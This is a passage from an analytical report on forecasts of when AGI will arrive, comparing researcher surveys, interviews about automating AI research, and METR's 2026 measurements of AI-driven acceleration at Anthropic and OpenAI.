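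Most researchers probably come up with a date on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than having a settled one. If so, neither 2047 nor 2116 was what researchers really believed in 2023. The gap between those dates is more than three times the 19 years by which the forecast for high-level machine intelligence has moved since 2016. A change of a few years between surveys is therefore meaningful only if the wording stayed the same, as it almost entirely has in this series. The gap between the answers to the two questions has roughly halved since 2022, perhaps because people answer more consistently about an event that feels close.

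The statistical analysis of the answers adds further uncertainty. AI Impacts asks some people for the probability of a milestone by each of three years, and others for the year by which it would reach each of three probabilities. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts must then fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If someone's highest answer is 30%, for example, they never gave a median, so the one attributed to them depends on which type of curve the analysts chose.

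Combining the curves makes the group's median unstable when researchers disagree widely. If one researcher is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2100, the average of their curves stays at 50% between those years. A third researcher's forecast could then move the median almost anywhere in that range.

### Doubts about the method

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents. It found that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The question was about a method and the answers contain no dates, although sceptics often cite the figure against two-year timelines. A researcher can believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea next year, or believe that scaling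 will work but only with computers that nobody will be able to afford before 2045.

The phrase "current approaches" has also become harder to interpret, because labs now train models much more heavily by reinforcement learning than they did when AAAI's respondents answered. This could reasonably be called either scaling up the old approach or a new approach, and the 76% may have disagreed among themselves about which it is.

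In a small poll from October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers, as Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Yet 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.

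Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought AGI was here or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 gave both answers, presumably because they expect the breakthrough to come soon.

Of these surveys of researchers, the Cybernews survey comes closest to the lab leaders' view, with nearly 47% choosing either "already" or "within two years". But even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten points in either direction. And nearly half of the 47% think AGI has already happened, an answer that depends more on how they understand the definition than on what they expect AI to do next.

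### Safety leaders

Specialists in AI safety expect AGI much sooner than the Institute's panel does. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on extinction-scale risks, surveyed attendees and published answers from the 59 who consented. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045. Forty-eight people also gave a year for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030.

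The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than humans. They asked when this would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it. The definition covers a good deal of physical work, and one respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only jobs done on computers.

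Even in this group, a two-year timeline was a minority view, as only 22% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The narrow spread of answers can hide individual uncertainty. Each answer is the midpoint of one person's range, so 59 very uncertain people could all have named years close to 2033.

People who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of preventing AI disasters, and those who worry about present-day harms from AI often work in other circles, so the group probably already leaned towards early dates. Critics added that the guests came largely from one cluster of like-minded people. An organiser called that fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critics overstated how much the meeting's agenda had influenced the answers.

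### Options that steer the answer

The Institute's panel has also produced a widely quoted forecast of rapid AI progress. In its first round, in the summer of 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's launch post, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

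Yarrow Bouchard criticised the survey's design in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Panellists had only three options, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could not say so. Seeing three options side by side may also lead panellists to think that each deserves a sizeable share of the probability.

As evidence that presentation can matter this much, Bouchard cited an earlier survey about the risk of human extinction. One way of asking produced a median of 5%. When people answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. The two cases are not quite parallel. People have little feel for tiny probabilities, so examples can change their answers by many orders of magnitude, while the answer of a panellist choosing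 between 10% and 40% can change far less.

Bouchard also objected that the Institute had not asked for a probability. Panellists instead predicted what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", and another sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both would answer 23%, but the first is sure that most of the panel will choose a different scenario.

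Connacher Murphy of the Institute agreed that the 23% figure needed the qualifier "best matching" and promised to add it to the report. In the same discussion, one of the panel's forecasters admitted misdescribing the question and suggested that it was too confusing to be useful.

The panel's later answers give the critics some support. If the 23% for the rapid scenario by 2030 is read as a probability, it is higher than the 20% that the median expert's later answers imply for AGI by 2039, even though the rapid scenario is at least as demanding as AGI. Part of the mismatch comes from comparing an average with a median. Bouchard's main criticisms do not apply to the dates from the AGI question, because it let panellists choose any year and asked for the probability that a majority would agree. Those dates are still forecasts of what other panellists will say.

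### People who don't answer, and people nobody asks

About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, compared with 15% in 2023. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, Grace argues that 15% is normal for a survey of that size. A comparable survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts paid its respondents and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

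Grace also checked whether people with a strong interest in AI safety had skewed the results. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence against the charge that worried respondents inflated the risk figures. It is weaker evidence that the timelines are unbiased, because people may have ignored the invitation for reasons unrelated to risk, such as thinking it silly to forecast AGI.

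Grace measured only one bias in the dates, and it makes them too late. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early.

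Frontier lab staff are scarce in these surveys. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and it thinks lab researchers are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less and less in the places it looks, as Portfolio reported. The Institute does have lab staff on its panel, but its summary of the AGI results gives one figure for all experts, so readers can't tell whether lab staff and economists gave different dates. In a related study of AI and the economy, Ezra Karger and colleagues merged the answers of 27 AI industry specialists with those of 25 policy experts, according to Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*.

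One large poll covers only lab employees. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff about the future of AI, while the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The reported results include no date for AGI, but two other answers are relevant to it.

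On average, Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, and 95% of them expected the company to employ more people within a year. Anthropic's official forecast was that AI able to do anything a remote worker can do would arrive by early 2027. An employee who was sure of that forecast should have given a figure much closer to 100%. An average of 75% would make sense if, for example, half of the staff expected AI to be able to do all of their work by 2030 and the other half expected it to be able to do only 50%.

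## Interviews with researchers inside and outside the labs

Interviewers can ask people for the reasoning behind their forecasts, which surveys rarely collect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most direct comparison of insiders and outsiders, based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews were about AI R&D automation rather than AGI, but many of the earliest AGI forecasts depend on that automation arriving first.

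### Who agreed to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) accepted. Seven worked at frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI) and four used to work at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. The other five were two researchers at big technology companies, a start-up founder and two people at nonprofits.

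The team found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences. The remaining ten came through personal contacts. Some were recommended by earlier interviewees, whom the team had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Others were contacts from MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study.

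Choosing people who have published on intelligence explosions is a good way to find considered opinions, but a poor way to learn what academics in general think. Even those who attacked the idea have probably taken it more seriously than most of their colleagues. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. The gap in views between labs and universities as a whole could therefore be wider than the gap among these 25 interviewees. Seniority may also explain some of the gap among the interviewees, since more than half of the academics were students and everyone from the labs was a research scientist.

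The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Severin Field then read the transcripts and listed recurring themes. To classify each person's overall position, the team gave Anthropic's model Claude the anonymised transcripts one at a time and told it to extract relevant quotations and choose a category, or none if the person's view was unclear.

Both steps have weaknesses. Field developed the themes alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same ones. And the example prompt the team published for Claude included the type of organisation the interviewee worked for. If the other prompts did the same, Claude may have read an ambiguous answer as more confident when it came from a lab employee. There is no evidence that this happened, but the team could check by removing that line and rerunning the classification.

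### A clear path or major obstacles

Most of the lab researchers thought that steady improvement of existing methods would lead to automated AI research. The academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Former lab staff had mixed views, and the people from other companies and nonprofits mostly saw major obstacles.

One lab researcher described a clear path from a model that is really good at coding to one that is superhuman at machine learning research. The researcher said the coding model would already be most of the way to being good at that research and would need only a little more work to surpass humans. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

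Interviewees did not always hold the view their employer would suggest. A professor gave one of the fullest descriptions of the clear path, in which AI searches through the many design choices that affect a model and keeps improving its own performance. The professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay about the interviews, reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected scaling trends to continue until AI matches human AI researchers. Only seven of the interviewees worked at frontier labs at the time, so at least five of those 12 worked elsewhere.

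Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain some doubt about explosive growth. At least two of the 16 must come from current or former lab staff, because only 14 interviewees were neither. Twelve interviewees expected AI to match human researchers, so at least three of them must also be among the 16 doubters. The two views are compatible because AI could, for example, do a researcher's job and still run short of computing power for experiments. One lab researcher objected to the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected something much more gradual.

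A single doubtful remark in an hour's conversation was enough to place an interviewee among the 16, so they were not necessarily all sceptics. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

The wording of the questions may have created some of the disagreement. The interviewers asked about AI "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, a definition they kept broad to avoid leading people. An assistant that writes half of a lab's code could meet it, and so could a system that replaces the lab's whole research staff. Someone picturing the assistant would see a clearer path to building it than someone picturing the replacement.

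The groups are also so small that two misclassified people could noticeably change the pattern. Some of the study's other counts are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expect companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced research abilities for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expect this. The contrast between labs and universities is probably real, since interviewees on both sides described it themselves, but its size is uncertain.

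### How each side explains the other

Interviewees offered four explanations for the divide. The simplest is that people who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join labs. They have a strong reason to leave a university for a company that is trying to build such AI, especially one that offers an enormous salary and research budget.

Researchers inside and outside the labs also differ in experience. A former lab researcher said that people inside remember what the models were like two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". An academic can read about the same progress, but usually months later and without having seen colleagues proved wrong.

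The more sceptical interviewees said that labs have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do now or will soon be able to do, because the labs depend on investors rather than peer reviewers.

The last explanation is academic culture. A professor described scepticism as a habit of the profession, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely.

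Lab staff were harsher about academics. One considered them less well informed about the issue than many politicians and members of the public. Another said that labs encourage these discussions even among employees who don't believe in AGI, whereas academics worry that the subject could cost them funding. All the lab researchers said that people in their labs regularly discuss AI that improves AI.

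In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the academic computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) explains how this caution developed. Researchers had earned a bad reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", periods of disappointment with the field, and they responded by favouring rigorous results over predictions. At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, a stranger sat down beside Conitzer and opened the conversation by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. The question took him aback, and he recalls that academics there were generally averse to such speculation.

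Conitzer thinks it healthy to doubt companies' claims about their own products, particularly before a stock market listing. But he questions whether any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product could do, and many of the employees who warn about the risks seem sincere to him. Hype is also a weaker explanation for these interviews than for an executive's speech, because Field's team promised anonymity and exaggerating would therefore have done little for an interviewee's employer. However, people can come to believe what their company keeps telling investors.

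Former lab staff could in principle help separate these explanations. People who leave should stay confident if their confidence came from seeing progress first-hand, but become less confident if it came from their employer's incentives or daily conversation with believers. The four former employees had mixed views, but four people are too few to support a conclusion, and doubters may have been more likely to leave. Even a larger sample would only help explain why insiders are confident, not show whether their forecasts are right.

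The apparent split between companies and universities may also be partly a split between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. A professor from China said that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies focus on applications that make money. Several interviewees described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom.

### Disagreement among people with similar experience

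Two smaller sets of interviews show how much researchers can disagree even when they do similar work. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI and published the results as *Automation of AI R&D*. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one. The others came from open-source projects, graduate programmes and a start-up.

Owen asked researchers what AI would do for their work over the next five years. Two expected agents that could write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a 20% to 50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper limit.

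All eight interviewees thought that automation over those five years would centre on tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Owen concluded that they mostly agreed on which problems would be hard for AI and disagreed mainly about when it would overcome them.

They also disagreed about how much an AI that could do only part of the job would help. Owen described an AI that could carry out a well-defined experiment on its own, such as replacing one component of a language model and testing the result. One participant said it would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and that researchers need to write such code themselves to understand what went wrong later. The two pessimists may have expected much the same abilities from AI as everyone else but found them less useful.

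Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) goes further and supposes that AI has already automated the whole job. In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each member of staff, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much intellectual labour, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate. The interviewees estimated how long a given amount of progress would take under these conditions.

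| Researcher | Time needed at the normal pace | Time needed with the AI copies | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
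| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Even the largest estimate is far below 900, because most researchers thought experiments would still have to wait for computing power. They disagreed about how much more the copies could learn from the same computers. Researcher 5 thought allocating people and machines better would speed up a project by 5%, while Researcher 3 guessed 10 to 100 times, with very wide uncertainty. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the overall speed-up to grow over a longer period, while Researcher 4 expected it to shrink, as it would if the copies used up the easy discoveries first.

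All five had worked inside leading companies, so a lack of inside experience can't explain why their estimates range from 1.5 to 20. Forethought acknowledged that it found them through its own professional networks and that they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so a broader sample might have disagreed even more.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with lab staff, academics, forecasters and policy specialists. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes two groups among those with strong views. One expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas.

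Participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how research works. Some thought each newly automated task would speed up the automation of the next, so obstacles would soon fall. Others thought the tasks AI can't do would limit the overall pace, however fast the rest became. Still others thought human researchers would keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do.

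People with either view can explain away evidence against it. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software and predict a sudden improvement once someone fixed it. When AI automates more of a lab's work, those who expect fast progress see the process speeding up, but those who expect slow progress can reply that the easy tasks are running out. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the argument in advance.

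Participants also disagreed about whether an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things, which matters more directly for AGI. Some thought it obviously would be. Others thought it would need costly new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field, which would delay AGI.

### Few dates, and an eventful year

The interviewers in the Field study did not ask for a year in any of their core questions, so the interviews contain few forecasts that anyone can check. One lab researcher came close to giving one, assuming that METR's 50% time horizon would keep doubling every four months and estimating that it might take another five doublings to reach 40 hours, a full working week. Five doublings would take 20 months, which points to the spring of 2027. The PhD student who doubted that AI could have field-changing ideas nevertheless expected it to find significantly more efficient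 ways to train models within one or two years.

The interviews also predate the events of 2026. Owen's two optimists had expected AI to be able to carry out experiments from a plain description by about 2029. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 comes close to that, although people still often have to step in. That autumn Conitzer used an ordinary account to ask an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt with no real detail on how to proceed, then tried various improvements when asked, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, as he expected from so little computing power. He thought the exercise mostly showed that AI can carry out the steps of the work, not that it can invent radically new methods. Fifteen of the 25 interviews in the Field study contain the same distinction between executing research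 and having the ideas for it.

Academic opinion has shifted since the interviews, though not all in one direction. Field notes that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. By November, Conitzer found it harder to sort people into futurists, academics and industry staff than in 2017, and very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time. But at another major conference, in Seoul that July, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told researchers not to worry about AI automating their jobs, saying it lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs in AI research, The Information reported.

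## Measurements from inside the labs and the case for two years

Researchers who argued in 2025 about AI speeding up AI research had little data, because the labs kept most of it private. Anthropic and OpenAI released some in the autumn of 2026, and several forecasters responded by moving their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

The case for a two-year timeline is that AI will keep improving at its recent pace or faster, and will speed up AI research. That research will produce better AI, which will speed up research further. Eventually, the argument goes, AI will do all of the research, and a lab that reaches this point will soon build AGI.

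| Claim | What people have measured | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving on trend | Benchmark scores, time horizons and pretraining loss up to late 2026 | That the trends will continue |
| AI speeds up AI research | A roughly doubled pace of improvement at Anthropic | How much of the doubling is due to AI |
| The speed-up compounds | Little, though METR saw no bottleneck for the next 12 months | That each gain in ability will keep bringing a further gain in speed |
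| AI takes over all AI research | How staff use AI now, which is mostly as an assistant | The date, by extending curves |
| Full automation soon leads to AGI | Nothing yet | The whole claim |

If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For that to reach 50%, each claim would need a chance of about 87%. AGI could also arrive soon by another route, such as a human breakthrough, so the chance of AGI arriving soon is at least the chance that all five claims are true.

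### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and the company's spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

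METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Most of the staff on the project held this view, though some disagreed. The team had not expected a large acceleration, because research runs into diminishing returns and depends heavily on growth in computing power. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

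The public version of METR's case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI devised. The index combines many benchmarks because a single benchmark stops being useful once models score near 100%. A statistical model uses the pattern of scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI is, then places all the AIs on one scale.

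METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Depending on the method of analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes all developers' models.

Anthropic had earlier estimated its pace at about 13.6 index points a year, so 1.9 times that would be roughly 26. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much stronger reasoning model o3 are 22 points apart, according to figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

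An index point is a statistical unit, though, and nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale is worth as much in practice as one near the bottom. METR said its estimate could be too high because it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check (which may overstate gains on real work), and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, more automation could speed up progress further, and the index has at times understated growth in real-world impact.

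### What the unreleased models add

Data from three internal models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, make it much harder to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz doubted that reading but accepted that it was tenable based on the public models alone. The internal models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

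Adding the internal models raises the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to METR's 1.9. The increase is small and well within the margin of error. More importantly, the internal models show the faster pace continuing across several releases, which a one-off jump would not produce.

The trend also continued after METR left. On 4 December Anthropic published data that include an unreleased model from November. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that this model scores well above Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest released model.

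This gives insiders a real but limited advantage. An outsider in October was working from models a few months older than those inside the lab. That lag can keep someone from noticing an acceleration that began only a year ago, but it can't by itself explain a twenty-year gap between forecasts.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

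Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to achieve it. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

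METR relied more on the unpublished evidence than on the published evidence, but the unpublished evidence is not necessarily stronger. METR cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can give METR's judgement some weight because it saw this evidence, but they can't treat the evidence as proof.

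### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

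Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, it can be converted into the typical probability (a geometric average) that a model gives the correct token. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to about 37% (e^−0.99), and GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%. The OpenAI model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

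In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

The multiple of seven is startling partly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

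Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He objected to using loss alone as an industry-wide limit. IT之家 lists the values he gave for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
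| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed while the index rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but the second-lowest score. So a sevenfold faster fall in loss means that a source of progress that had nearly stopped producing gains at OpenAI is producing them again, while reinforcement learning is still delivering gains too. It does not mean that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast.

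Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubtful. One known problem is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which can shift the loss without changing the model's ability. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the change could distort the slow years more easily than the steep fall in 2026. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data and method of splitting text. That is close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other company can reach similar values on the same test.

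### What caused the acceleration

Anthropic and OpenAI both sped up in 2026, but the explanations differ widely. METR's best guess, which is very uncertain, is that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in its loss to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

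Both accounts can be right, because METR was explaining the benchmark performance of finished models and OpenAI was explaining pretraining. Anthropic may also use AI more effectively in its research. But OpenAI's explanation weakens the argument that gains will compound. If one lab can accelerate sharply for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research, so can another, and long-planned investments do not automatically produce a second acceleration.

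METR did rule out one alternative with confidence, that Anthropic had started scaling up training compute faster than before. McCandlish has since said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, 凤凰网 reports. However, METR's finding concerns training, and extra computing power for experiments could speed up research even if the final training runs grew no faster.

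In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains why METR gave less weight to other possible causes of the acceleration. A hiring spree, a trove of new data or a big research breakthrough might have started it, but none of them explains why it has lasted. METR thought such causes probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI became the main cause.

Another possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four capability measures than a single straight trend from 2023 would predict. Separate trends for reasoning and other models fitted those three best, and the trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, so the change began inside the period METR used as its baseline.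 The arrival of reasoning models therefore can't easily explain why Anthropic sped up again after October 2025, although better ways of training them could.

On METR's central estimates, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as normal, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. Employees told METR that AI did this mostly by assisting people and did little of the research entirely on its own, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

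### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's gain does not fully carry over to the company, which has other constraints. It is also unclear what respondents meant. For AI to make all of someone's work 12 times as fast, it would have to eliminate 92% of the hours that work used to take, including hours spent in meetings or waiting for experiments. Someone whose programming has become 12 times as fast might give the same answer even though half of their job has barely changed.

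Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the gain from code output instead of researchers' own sense of their productivity. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of preliminary research, Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. The gain in research is much smaller than the gain in code because people write the most valuable code first, then write more of the rest when code becomes easier to produce.

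An earlier poll put the productivity gain from Mythos at fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question, say how long people spent answering it, and say how large senior figures such as Kaplan think the true acceleration is. The author would have radically shortened their timelines if they had believed the fourfold figure. The later polls suggest that employees find each new model more useful than the last, but they don't measure how much faster the company is moving.

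### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found that the survey behind much of this argument was small, coarse and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automated all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the evidence in the report alone.

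Anthropic published its next risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported.

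Anthropic's public account made its research look slower than it was, even though the company was preparing to sell shares. This bears on the charge that labs exaggerate their progress to impress investors. But Anthropic also had a reason to be modest, because reaching its threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress, brings obligations. Rodriguez says that by then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

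Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company telling the US securities regulator that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast. METR's central figures also put AI's own contribution a little short of a doubling, but they are so imprecise that Ajeya Cotra could reasonably conclude from the same report that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

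### Extending the time horizon

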